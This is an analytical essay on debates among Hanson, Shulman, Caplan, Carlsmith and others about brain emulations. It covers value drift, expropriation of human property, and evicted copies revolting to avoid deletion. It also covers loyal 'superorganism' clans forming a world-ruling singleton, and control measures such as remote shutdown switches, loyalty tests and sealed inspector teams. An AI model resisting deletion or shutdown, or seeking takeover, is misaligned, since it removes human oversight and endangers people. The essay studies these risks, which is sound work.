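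Everyone might come to agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without it, the argument can even lead a person to distrust her own later self, whose values might shift a little after a book or a love affair. Emulation would make this a practical problem. Two copies of one woman would start out identical but differ slightly after a year in different jobs. On the strictest version of the argument, neither could then safely give the other control of the future.

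Carlsmith doesn't hold that version. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with such power than an AI that cared only about making paperclips. He concludes from the argument that much of the danger comes from the power itself. People have never shared a single set of goals, and they live together partly because no one can impose theirs on everyone else. He adds that dividing power among many minds isn't enough if all the powerful ones are indifferent to you.

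In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that if powerful strangers with different values were inherently bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too. Yet few people would expect to live better in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion, even though each person in the smaller world would have a larger share of the power. The reader acknowledged that things could go badly if the newcomers were warlike or united against everyone else.

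By 2025, Carlsmith had explained more clearly when small differences matter. He compared recognising a cat in a photograph with producing the most catlike image possible. Two people with slightly different ideas of a cat will agree about nearly every photograph, but their perfect cats could look quite different. Everyday honesty is more like recognising cats. An emulated accountant has to recognise theft and refuse to take part in it, which she can do without sharing her clients' idea of a perfect universe, though her own idea would matter a great deal if she were free to build it.

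AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who observed that maximising many kinds of goal quickly creates an interest in controlling everything. Most people never pursue a goal that far, because work, family and the need for sleep distract them. It is hard to guess whether an emulated person would still be so easily distracted after a hundred upgrades.

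### What descendants should inherit

Hanson did not expect later generations to keep today's values, and he was fairly calm about it. In *Two Visions of Heritage* (9 December 2008), he described our inheritance as a stock of innovations, built up through competition, in our cells, minds and economic habits. He counted beliefs and values as part of that stock and expected them to keep changing as it grew. Emulations would rely far less on innovations from biology, hunting and farming, but still heavily on those from human minds and industry. Later, someone might make AIs by moving the contents of minds into new designs. Hanson thought the present generation's job was mostly to avoid disasters and pass the stock on with some additions.

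He contrasted this with the vision he attributed to Yudkowsky, in which a small team of geniuses builds an AI that takes over the world and "forever loves" whatever the team wanted it to love. If the team chose badly, the universe would become a vast horror. Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly".

He was more interested in what was good in Hanson's future. If hardly anyone in it valued the things Hanson valued, he asked, which of those things did Hanson expect to get anyway? If the answer was none, he said, people should take almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of changed values, Hanson described emulations who are only mildly upset by death when many other recent copies of them survive. He could understand that attitude, and it didn't seem terrible to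 him.

The example is mild, and it doesn't address Yudkowsky's question about which good things would last. But it shows that emulations could come to think about their own deaths in a way most people now would find strange, even if no engineer edited them. Their circumstances might be enough to cause this, even before any selection among them.

Hanson has since accused people who fear AI of "othering" it, meaning that they treat it as an alien group to hate and control. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in the essay before *An even deeper atheism* in the same series, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill and steal, and more likely to want a worthless future. Hanson thinks both expectations are wrong, so he attributes the extra fear to favouritism towards one's own group. He argues that AIs will be fairly like us, because they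 will have to fit into human social roles, and that future humans will be less like us than we imagine.

Carlsmith finds Hanson's first claim under-argued, since a machine can fit into the human economy without having human values. He also points out that people like Yudkowsky don't object to a mind because of what it is made of. Hanson's claim is much stronger for emulations, which begin with human motives whatever job they do. It would be prejudice to fear an unedited copy of a kind person simply because she runs on a computer.

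The second claim is harder to answer. Hanson often asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of the process that produced them, and that a population devoted to maximising suffering would be too. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks would approve of us after full reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he should be pleased that his descendants abolished it. But Hanson doesn't think reason did much to change values, which suggests that Aristotle would stay horrified, and that we would be horrified by our own descendants. Carlsmith thinks this gives us a reason to influence what later generations want, though he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about doing so.

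A new emulation offers about as much assurance as the person she was copied from. She keeps that person's kindness and grudges, and her employer can rely on what her friends know of her as long as she lives among others who can refuse her or stop her. That may be enough alignment for ordinary work. Her human origin provides much less assurance after engineers have altered her hundreds of times to make her cheaper or smarter. Even before those changes, it couldn't guarantee what she would do with unchecked power over the world, because no human has ever had that power.

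## Whether emulations would respect human property and human lives

Hanson would rather rely on others being able to refuse or stop an emulated worker than on her motives. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, he recalled that when he asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like in the future, most wanted weak, short-lived ones with no values of their own. At a workshop around the same time, most of two dozen experts were willing to accept very capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the big picture.

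### Law instead of shared values

Hanson asked readers to imagine having to move to another country of their choice. Most, he argued, would look for a place where people wanted their skills, sold good things cheaply and didn't rob them, rather than start by surveying the inhabitants' values. He applied the same standard to robots that are not yet vastly more capable than humans. If robots get what they want mainly through trade, he argued, people needn't care much what robots want.

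Once robots are vastly more capable than humans, humans are like retirees choosing where to settle. They have no skills to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson wrote that in such a rich world, their "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable place, though not a central one.

Hanson expected robots to leave humans their property because the robots would use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. *The Age of Em* makes this argument about emulations, in a passage Caplan quoted on Econlib in June 2016. We don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because we know and like some of them. Hanson recognized that the comparison is weak in one respect, since workers today expect to retire but no emulation expects to become a biological human. He answered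 that retired emulations would be vulnerable in similar ways.

The blogger Guive makes a similar argument about AI systems in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), which cites Hanson's post. Guive asks why the rest of America doesn't seize Alaska, which has roughly a trillion dollars of wealth that the federal government doesn't own. The other 49 states could change the constitution and would easily win a war. Guive thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because taking everything Alaskans own would destroy trust in property everywhere and wreck the economy.

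This works only if the other owners think they might be next, and history is not very reassuring. Nazi Germany took the homes and businesses of its Jews before killing them, while most other Germans kept their property. The Ottoman state seized the property of its Armenians, many of whom were prosperous. Guive draws a more hopeful lesson from the pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry. But Niemöller turned against it too late to help its first victims.

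Guive accepts that the argument fails if one mind becomes so powerful that it needs nobody else, if the new minds are so good at coordinating that they don't need property rights, or if they agree to respect property only among themselves. The last is a particular worry with emulations, because everyone could tell who was a biological human and no emulation would ever become one.

Emulations could also take human property without breaking the law. Hanson noted in the 2009 post that natives of a democracy might worry about immigrants voting to overturn the laws under which they prosper. If a trillion emulations had the vote, eight billion humans would cast less than 1% of the votes, and a tax on idle investors would be an obvious proposal. *Superintelligence 18* expressed doubt that theft or clever manoeuvring would cost humans much of their property, but gave no detailed reason.

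In a discussion of a follow-up post on Overcoming Bias, a commenter said that voters today don't eliminate the sick or take everything from the idle rich because they love their sick relatives, feel some compassion for strangers and think that parents may provide for their children. If that is right, the law protects weak people largely because of what voters value, and human investors would need emulated voters to have similar values.

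Another commenter in the same discussion said that about two wars start each year, and that most are small but very large ones are too common to ignore. The commenter added that governments may have killed 250 million people in the twentieth century, but still thought the figures supported Hanson. Any one person was much more likely to die of ordinary medical causes, which suggested that mass killing usually has too many drawbacks for anyone to undertake it for weak reasons. Someone else replied that a single extermination would be enough to end humanity.

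### The Alices and the Bobs

In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman (2008) raised a harder problem that arises within Hanson's own scenario. Shulman imagined a Google server farm that houses millions of copies of Alice, a programmer expert in one language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob trained in that language can do the work more cheaply, and the Alices learn that Google will soon evict them. Shulman asked whether they would accept eviction or use "politics, violence, and any means necessary" to get enough capital to survive. Most other emulations would expect the same fate before long, so the Alices could look for allies among them.

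He summed up the argument in four steps.

1. Owners of capital invest where the return is highest, so copies of the most productive templates come to make up the great majority of the population.
2. Those copies don't necessarily keep much of the wealth they produce. Investors can choose among many people to scan and train, and can rent hardware to anyone, so the gains go to them. Emulations without capital of their own stay near subsistence.
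3. The capacity for political or violent action often depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal title to capital.
4. Owners are therefore likely to lose their property unless they have a reliable way to make emulations obey at the cost of their own lives, either by force or by controlling what they want.

In the earlier wage example, emulations earn $1 an hour, and the owners of land, buildings and tools collect as much as all the workers together. If the workers seized that income and shared it equally, each would have $2 an hour. An emulation with years of steady work ahead might not go to war for an extra $1 an hour, but the Alices would be fighting for their lives.

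The third step is the easiest to dispute. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* wrote that through most of history rich people did feel safe among the poor. But the poor did not usually expect their landlords to kill them within a few years, and the rich could hire guards. In an emulation economy, the guards would also be emulations, who could foresee their own evictions.

Speed would make the owners' position worse. Yudkowsky, whom Shulman quotes, did not believe emulations would let slower, less numerous humans trade them as assets for more than a week of human time. For an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a human, that week lasts 19 years. Rebels might spend what felt to them like years preparing a revolt before their human owners heard about it.

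Hanson had dismissed the fear of a conquering clan, arguing that profit-seeking projects would not choose pathologically loyal people to scan and that even twins fight. Shulman replied that this conflicted with Hanson's own scenario, in which human investors keep their wealth only if whole lineages regularly submit to what Shulman called genocide. He argued that the owners would probably lose everything without that much obedience, but that if they could secure it, someone could also use obedient emulations to make himself ruler of the world.

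### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered the next day, in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He thought Shulman was mistaking the attitudes of a rich society for human nature. People with an ordinary range of personalities have lived in cultures that accepted mass slavery, the killing of unproductive old people and starvation among the poor, and most of those cultures were not totalitarian. Ours is rich enough to hold "luxurious attitudes" about death.

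This history shows that people can come to accept such things, but the first emulations would be scanned from people with the luxurious attitudes Hanson describes. The emulations would have to lose those attitudes somehow, though fast ones would at least have time to do so.

Hanson also suggested that lenders could avoid most revolts by ordinary means. They could secure the hardware against tenants who refused to leave, replace old versions gradually, and avoid housing many copies together if their skills would become obsolete at the same time. A clan whose members had learned several trades would survive if one trade became obsolete. Employers could prefer people with no history of rebellion, and copies of the same mind could own the hardware and carry out the evictions. He didn't know which of these would work best, but bet that something would work.

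Another possibility was a guaranteed retirement, perhaps an endless one, in cheap, slow virtual reality. Hanson added that cultures that rarely had revolts even without this guarantee should have a substantial competitive advantage. That advantage seems small for workers with long careers. If an emulation costs $1 an hour to run at full speed, running it at a thousandth of that speed costs about $9 a year, ignoring storage. A fund of about $20 could cover that indefinitely if it earned 45 percent a year, the growth rate in Hanson's model. An employer who denied retirement to a worker with a ten-year career would save only that $20 and would give the worker a reason to revolt.

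The guarantee is expensive only for copies with very short lives. One of Hanson's two-hour plumbers costs $2 to run, so a $20 pension would raise the cost of using him to $22. Employers would have a strong reason to look for people who don't mind ending so soon.

### Whether the power to evict is the power to rule

Shulman agreed in the comments that such methods could work. He argued that Hanson's scenario implied powerful means of control, which a leading government would be tempted to use. He wrote that competition between states used to prevent anyone from suppressing more efficient ways of life, but that the number of independent powers is falling. An early lead in emulations, he thought, might let one of them end the competition. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would establish a singleton with carefully chosen values.

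Hanson replied that we already repossess cars and check whether job applicants have a peaceful work history. He thought neither practice was remotely enough to produce a totalitarian world regime. He said that without a model of how such a regime would arise, Shulman sounded as paranoid as people who feared that less privacy on the internet would make the United States totalitarian. Shulman said he had a detailed model but would need several posts to explain it.

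Shulman and Hanson were partly arguing about different claims. Shulman had written that a takeover would be feasible if owners had that much control, and Hanson denied that a takeover would clearly follow.

Hanson is right that it doesn't follow. A lender who can repossess a million cars can't use them to conquer a country. Repossession works because courts, police and rival lenders accept it, and they would stop if the lender took cars from people who had paid. A thousand landlords who can each shut down their own defaulting tenants have much less power than a ruler who can shut down anyone. Staggered evictions would also keep the number of desperate tenants small at any one time. If each worker's skills last five years and evictions are spread evenly, only about one worker in 1,800 is evicted on a given day.

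But these tools would still make it easier for a ruler to suppress opponents. If every landlord's hardware had a remote switch and a government gained access to all the switches, it could disable its opponents within hours. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether one organisation can take over the means of eviction, which Hanson's comparison with car loans doesn't address.

When obedience depends on what emulations want, a would-be ruler needs more than soldiers who accept death. An Alice who doesn't mind her own eviction may still refuse to shoot strangers. A project would also have to look for loyalty, as Shulman's imagined national project did. It could use the kind of tests that Hanson recommends for finding peaceful tenants, which include simulated revolts in virtual reality.

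Choosing workers by how they behave in a simulated revolt also selects for what the population wants. This is a limited form of value-aligned design, and it serves the landlords first. Hanson's hope for law also depends on what robots value, since he asks for "capable law-abiding robots". One reader of the 2009 post pointed out that if builders can make robots value obedience to the law, they have no obvious reason to instill only that value.

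Hanson stops there because he fears the people who would choose the values. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he called those who want thorough control over their descendants' values "value totalitarians". He thought their plan required either every team to agree on good values or the first successful team to stop all the others, and he was wary of anyone with that much power. He still said the plan deserved consideration. A reader who disagreed with him about AI thought the criticism would make sense if someone proposed heavy-handed control of emulations, because emulations don't need anyone to supply their values.

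Checking tenants for a violent history is much weaker than that sort of control. But if Hanson relies on such checks to protect human owners, he can't also say that the emulations' values hardly matter to those owners. At the least, the emulations must be unwilling to rebel when they have a good chance of success.

### Who is a party to the bargain

Shulman also objected by drawing on a post in which Hanson had called morality overrated. In that post, Hanson had argued for deals between people who exist now, based on what they actually want, even if powerless groups such as animals and future generations get little. Shulman thought that largely selfish humans who could make such a deal would probably agree to avoid Hanson's emulation economy.

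Hanson answered that possible people, if they could join the deal, would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. He added that if no one's choices harm outsiders, a free labour market should be Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. A deal to restrain copying therefore couldn't benefit everyone.

Shulman replied that people who may never exist can't take part in a deal today. This seems right about bargaining, whatever we owe future people morally, because a possible emulation has nothing to offer and can't refuse to cooperate. By Hanson's standard in the earlier post, it should count for very little.

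Hanson then argued instead that no emulations exist today, and that anyone alive who can save some capital would benefit enormously if nobody restrained the growth of emulations. This argument doesn't depend on possible people, but it leaves out everyone who can't save, and it assumes that savers keep what they own, when Shulman's argument was that they might not. Shulman's argument also undermines the appeal to Pareto optimality, because a landlord who crowds in more desperate tenants raises the risk of revolt for every other owner and bears only a small part of that risk.

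### A hundred generations a year

Caplan attacked Hanson's hope for human retirees with a short calculation. Emulations experience thousands of years in one human year, so perhaps a hundred generations pass. If each generation has only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance that none does is 0.995^100, or about 61 percent. Humans would then have roughly a 40 percent chance each year of losing everything.

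The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 0.05 percent per generation, the yearly risk falls to about 5 percent. The calculation also assumes the same risk in every generation, however long peace has lasted, although a long peace might strengthen the habits that preserve it. To an emulation running a thousand times faster than us, shares that a human acquired a year ago would seem like a thousand-year-old claim.

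In a reply that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson said that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from telling people not to worry. He said he could offer few guarantees and could say little about what would happen after the era of emulations. Caplan asked whether his calculation was wrong, and if so, why.

Hanson and Caplan debated in New York in October 2016. Caplan wrote on Econlib later that year that Hanson had given a 30 percent chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30 percent. Even as an upper limit, that is a high figure for Hanson, who argues that law should protect us.

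### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan didn't expect this disaster, because he thought employers would choose emulations that never rebel. He argued in July 2016 that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't treat them as human either. Humans would initially decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and self-interest would lead them to enslave the copies. They would select for docility from the start, and kinder treatment would only become more expensive as the economy grew. He concluded that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality.

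In another Econlib post that month, he predicted that people would treat emulations worse than animals, and more like characters in a video game. He argued that docile slaves are also cheaper, because their owners needn't spend anything on frightening them. He doesn't believe emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, with humans rich and safe.

Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias. Owners used pain and close control mostly for simple work, such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. For jobs that needed judgement or offered chances for sabotage, they usually gave slaves more discretion and let them keep some of their earnings. Hanson expected most emulation jobs to be complex, so he thought debt would serve investors about as well as ownership. He found no data on what buyers paid for docility. Personality research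 links docility most strongly with neuroticism, which makes workers less productive.

The review was quick and contains errors. It puts slaves at about 10 percent of the population of the American South, but the 1860 census counted about a third. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, quoted the passage with that figure when he objected that some of the review's statements were wrong. The mistake weakens Hanson's claim that slavery is usually a minority arrangement, but not his point about complex work.

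Caplan replied that most research on motivation studies workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they produced a bomb quickly under threat of death. He thought fear often failed in the past because owners didn't know what each slave could do, so they set quotas that forced them to punish people who were already doing their best. Copying would solve this, because an owner could threaten a few dozen copies of one worker with death, see how much they accomplish, and then demand as much from every other copy.

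That works for a task that every copy does the same way. Peter McCluskey, a commenter on Caplan's post, pointed out that if a human checked on emulated workers once a day, three or four years would pass for the workers between checks, and the fastest managers might work for millennia between inspections. He compared the ordinary workers with sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner would have to rely on other emulations to supervise.

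Subsistence wages also remove much of the usual profit from slavery. A free emulation earns little more than her running costs, and a slave costs just as much to run, so an owner saves little by not paying her. He gains only if fear makes her produce enough extra to more than cover the cost of watching her. A commenter on Hanson's review similarly argued that if workers earn 0.1 percent more than subsistence, monitoring that costs 0.1 percent uses up the whole gain.

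Hanson also noted in *Caplan Debate Status* that early scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would have to be volunteers who believed that their emulations were human and would be treated decently, or someone would have to kill them against their will. But he admitted in his review that attitudes to slavery could change later. If the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill every job where it was profitable.

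Hanson's argument about complex work is stronger than Caplan's, though neither has evidence about workers whom an employer can copy and test by the thousand. Caplan is more confident than Hanson that humans would stay rich and safe, but his confidence depends entirely on owners choosing what emulations want and on those choices lasting through a hundred generations a year.

If the docility wore off, he would have left the emulations with very little reason to spare anyone. Guive recalls that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of the remaining French. Savings, a pension and a court that hears her complaints give an emulation something to lose in a revolt, and an Alice evicted without them lacks that reason for restraint even if she is as law-abiding as the woman she was copied from.

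## Whether copies that share values would outcompete everyone else

Employers who use very short-lived copies have a reason to prefer people who don't mind ending. In a 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman took this idea much further. He argued that groups of copies who accept their own deletion and stay loyal to one another would produce more than emulations who want to go on living, would crowd them out of the market, and might end up governing the world. In a 2010 seminar at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman compared such groups to the social insects.

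### Fresh copies for every task

People's output varies a great deal over a day because they get tired, bored and distracted, and they have to sleep. A clan can save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when she worked best. For each short task, the clan starts a copy from that moment and deletes it when the task is done, which frees the hardware for another fresh copy. For a longer job, such as a lawsuit, one copy first reads the files. The clan then saves her state again and starts a new copy from that point for each document it has to draft. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

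Suppose a mind produces 100 units of work an hour at its peak and 60 on average, counting tired hours and sleep, and that each unit sells for a cent. A clan whose members accept deletion can always run copies at their peak, so it can pay up to $1 for an hour of hardware. An emulation who wants to go on living also has to pay for hardware while she is tired or asleep, so she can afford at most 60 cents an hour. While hardware rents for 50 cents, both make a profit. That profit gives both a reason to make more copies, which pushes up the rent. Once the rent passes 60 cents, she faces eviction, while the clan still makes almost 40 cents an hour.

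A much smaller advantage would have the same effect. If peak copies produced only 62 units an hour, the rent could settle at 61 cents and she would still lose her hardware. For this reason, Shulman expected superorganisms to make up most of the population in an unregulated market.

He thought that better training might matter even more. Running rested copies raises output once, but improvements in training accumulate, because the best copies from one mass experiment become the starting point for the next. Some methods would work only on the minds a clan had tested them on, so rivals could not borrow them and the clan's lead would grow.

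If an improved emulation copies herself without limit, her wage falls to the cost of hardware, leaving nothing to pay for the experiments that improved her. Software companies use patents and copyright to prevent unlimited copying, but Shulman expected the temptation to pirate minds to be far greater, because firms would spend much more on emulated labour than they spend on any program today. A superorganism could limit copying without help from the courts, since no member would sell extra copies of herself on the side. In the example, a clan with no equally productive rival could stop copying when the rent reached 61 cents, which would price out everyone else and leave the clan 39 cents an hour.

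The clan can use the same saved states to keep its members loyal, by replacing each copy before experience changes what she wants. Shulman concluded that a clan could make any number of workers with the same stable motives.

### Why a copy might agree to deletion

Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, called ending copies a "huge potential source of conflict", because each would be a full emulation of a human brain with its own identity. The reviewer added that a copy with only enough energy and computing time for its task would have little room to plan an escape.

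Shulman's argument doesn't require most people to accept deletion, because a clan needs only one suitable person to scan. Her reasons for accepting don't matter. She might agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character, whoever carries it on. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards the view that she survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. But the traveller's successor remembers everything up to the journey, whereas a deleted copy's sisters have no memory of her last hour. Shulman acknowledges that the survey did not ask about copies related in this way.

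Another person might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause. Shulman's example is a soldier willing to die for her country, who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Caplan asked on Econlib why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, given that Hanson expected the world to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group.

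Even a selfish person has a reason to make her copies care about one another. Suppose a woman who cares only about her own future selves is about to be copied. Both copies will be her future selves, so she wants both to do well. By her standards, it is best if each copy cares about the other as much as about herself, so she would welcome training that made them do so. But if she waits until after the copying, each copy may care only about her own future.

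Two copies with identical values might still fight over the last available server if each puts its own survival first, so shared values are not enough to ensure cooperation. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Shulman made a similar point, writing that a superorganism needs members who put the group's needs, as a particular chain of command expresses them, above their own lives. Those members could disagree about almost everything else.

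### Armies, inspectors and Shulman's advice

A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thought a ban might not last. If economies double every few weeks, one country that allows superorganisms could soon have most of the world's wealth and weapons. Other countries would then have to drop their bans or accept its dominance.

He also thought that these clans would be more willing to fight. He imagined two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of emulations who care about their own survival. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Emulations who fear death would see a 90 percent chance of dying as a disaster, but the superorganisms would see the loss as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, since they could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and replace the dead.

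Shulman's example is right about fear but leaves out the cost of the hardware. Hanson notes in his chapter summaries of *The Age of Em* that emulations who needn't fear death would still fear the destruction of war. An attacker that lost 90 percent of its economy would have to grow tenfold to recover, which takes more than three months if the economy doubles every month and five years if it doubles every 18 months. A third power of the same original size that stayed out of the war would be ten times as large as the winner. The example works much better with only two powers, because then the winner has no rival left.

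Loyal copies would also be useful to whoever governed. A state could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one saved mind and replace each copy before its views changed. It could also assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman thought a state could use this power to prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction or to protect a liberal democratic constitution. A state could also use it to create a permanent totalitarian regime.

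Two countries that distrust each other could use saved states of emulations to enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies from its own ruling clan to a joint inspection team. The team would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering, and its messages would be short and public, making it hard to hide codes in them. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently. Regularly restoring the team to its saved state would erase any secrets it had learned, so a country could admit it without fearing that the other side would use those secrets to plan an attack. Shulman argued that if more countries joined, these arrangements could eventually form a singleton.

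Shulman concluded from this that superorganisms raise the risk of a singleton with bad values, a danger Bostrom had described, because they make a singleton easier to form. They also reduce a second danger Bostrom described, that unrestrained competition will destroy most of what people care about, because a singleton could restrain it. But competition would probably change the emulations before any singleton formed, and those who formed it might have quite inhuman values. Shulman therefore advised people to try to make the first emulations benevolent through careful selection, testing and cultivation.

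Shulman makes the most direct case in the debate that design matters for emulations. He argues that a few early choices about whom to scan and how to train the emulations could decide what sort of government the world has, even if no single project gets far ahead of the rest. But he called his paper a very brief sketch, and it doesn't estimate what loyalty on this scale would cost.

### What loyalty costs

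Hanson answered in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that cooperation can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubted that shared values are an easy way to get them. People can want exactly the same thing and still coordinate badly, as when two friends who want to have lunch together go to different cafés.

He also argued from biology and business that if sharing values brought such large benefits with so few drawbacks, we should see more of it on a large scale. Instead, the parts of one animal's brain share goals more closely than the members of a family or a species do, and a team is more united than a nation.

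This is reasonable evidence about groups whose members start out different, but copies start out the same. A better comparison might be the trillions of cells in a human body, which descend from one fertilised egg. They cooperate, and many die when the body needs them to. Copying also makes loyalty cheaper to check. A company has to assess every person it hires, while a clan can test one template and use the result for every copy. If the tests cost $10 million and the clan makes a million copies, testing adds $10 to the cost of each.

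Hanson's stronger objection was that copies' values may change along with their skills as they learn different jobs, because values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. Finding and removing the differences could be expensive. He suspected that Shulman thought of a mind's values as a small file that a large organisation could store in all its parts at little cost.

Shulman's method doesn't need a separate file of values, because restoring a saved state resets the whole mind. But restoring it also erases everything the copy has learned. Suppose the emulation who produces 60 units an hour gets 1 percent better at her job every week. After a year she produces about 100, as much as the clan's peak copies, who have learned nothing in that time. The clan could let a few members work for years and make its short-lived copies from them, but it would then have to check regularly whether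 those few still shared its values.

A clan that relied on a single template would lose even more. Hanson argued that there may be no easy way to combine in one mind what different specialists have learned, and that the copy who is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist in that task. A clan could keep a separate template for each trade, but it would then have to test a thousand diverging minds. These losses might be smaller than they seem, because Hanson also argues in *The Age of Em* that innovation matters less to emulations than to us, though he thinks it still matters greatly.

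He added that evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so if it were easy to make people much more loyal without losing something else, such as mental agility, that might already have happened. This argument is weaker, because evolution could not save a copy of a worker's mind in the morning and restore it at night.

If Hanson is right about drift, the danger Shulman's paper describes is smaller, because a cruel clan would find it hard to keep its members united for long. But Shulman's advice is also less useful, because a kind clan would find it just as hard to preserve the values its makers chose.

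### Contracts instead of shared aims

Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade could cheaply provide most of the gains that Shulman expected. Farmers who couldn't grow enough food have always risked starvation, and more efficient farmers have often replaced them, without any devotion to a common cause. Emulations have the added advantage that they can agree to the terms of a copy's life before it begins, accepting that she will start with certain resources and end when she can no longer pay to live. Hanson allowed that this would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but thought it would select much less strongly than a superorganism would.

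Clans would need property law in any case, because loyalty within a clan does not stop outsiders from stealing its members and enslaving them. Once courts exist to prevent that, Hanson argued, they could also settle disputes between copies of the same person with little extra effort.

But contracts work poorly for copies with very short lives. People usually keep a contract partly because breaking it would later cost them money or hurt their reputation, and neither penalty can affect a copy who will end in an hour. The owner of the hardware can make sure that she ends on time but can't use the threat of a bad reference to make her work carefully. She will work carefully if she cares about the copy who continues or about the clan's reputation, and that concern is already a shared value.

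Even so, this is far less than the armies Shulman describes would need. A plumber may do a decent job for the sake of the copy who goes home that evening, but he may not be willing to die for every other plumber in his clan.

### The clans of *The Age of Em*

In a note added to his reply, Hanson accepted that some workers would share values, because all those doing a certain range of tasks would be copies of one intensely trained emulation. They would find it a little easier to cooperate, but he saw no particular reason for this to spread to larger groups. At most, he thought, Shulman had shown that organisations might become somewhat larger.

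Judging by his own book, "somewhat larger" could mean enormous. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. A thousand people is about one in eight million of those alive today. If there were a trillion emulations and nearly all of them belonged to 1,000 clans, those clans would average about a billion members each.

A few people could fill many jobs because copying magnifies small differences in ability. Sotala and Valpola (2012) point out in *Coalescing Minds* that if the best worker in a field is a tenth of a percent better than the second best and doesn't mind being copied, every employer might choose the best one. In a large profession, that difference could give the best worker millions of times as many copies as the second best.

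Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than we trust our families or than identical twins trust each other. Clans would act as units when borrowing money, negotiating wages and taking part in politics, and would try to keep members from arguing or competing with one another. He also expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work. He estimates that using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three but loses what they might have learned. He therefore accepts much of the first step in Shulman's argument.

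But Hanson expects most emulations to work in teams that include members of other clans, and to identify more with their job and teammates than with distant copies of themselves, so he doesn't think these clans would act like superorganisms. He thinks clan nepotism would be a bigger problem than family nepotism is today, because a manager might favour workers who were once the same person as her. Firms and cities would need strong rules against it. He expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics, with a good deal of costly lobbying.

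The same book gives some support to Shulman's fears about government. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are now, because they could run faster than their subjects and give positions of trust to their own short-lived copies. They could also reassure the public with a "safe", a sealed space where two copies share secrets and only a yes or no comes out. A ruler could use one to convince a sceptic that he would agree with her if he knew what she knew. The safe is similar to Shulman's sealed team of inspectors, though Hanson does not expect it to lead to a single world power.

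### Merging different minds

In these arguments, copies remain separate people. Sotala had already questioned whether this was realistic in the long term in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* (2009). Sotala's 2012 paper with Valpola describes "coalescence", in which connections between two brains let each use what the other knows, and the two may eventually become one mind.

Sotala and Valpola propose connecting different people's brains to merge their minds. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and cutting those fibres can leave a patient with what seem to be two separate minds. The 2006 electrode array that Sotala and Valpola cite had only 96 contacts. With emulations, though, linking one person's neurons to another's may be little different from linking neurons within a single brain, which would make connecting them a software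 problem.

Coalescence could solve the problem Hanson saw in combining specialists. An economist and a physicist who merged might notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Merging could also reduce free-riding, in which people do less than their share and hope others will make up for it. It might also replace some treaties. In one of the paper's examples, a mind that wants to protect Finland's economic interests merges with one that wants to protect Sweden's, and neither can betray the deal afterwards because neither still exists separately.

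Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they skip many technical details. Once physically linked, each side would still have to learn what the other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take months or years when a brain adapts to an artificial extension. If two emulations needed a year, they could finish in less than nine hours at a thousand times human speed, and the clan could then copy the result. Shulman's trial and error on willing copies might help with the other technical problems.

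Trust could be harder to establish. An enemy might build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join a rival's coalescence. Two minds might also wrongly believe that they agree. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who discover after merging that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

If merging works, they expect competition to favour people who don't care about remaining separate individuals. They list as an open question whether memories and skills can pass from one mind to another without values. If values come along too, a clan that absorbs a rival's best engineers would also absorb some of their values. After a hundred mergers, the tests the clan ran on its first template would be a poor guide to its aims.

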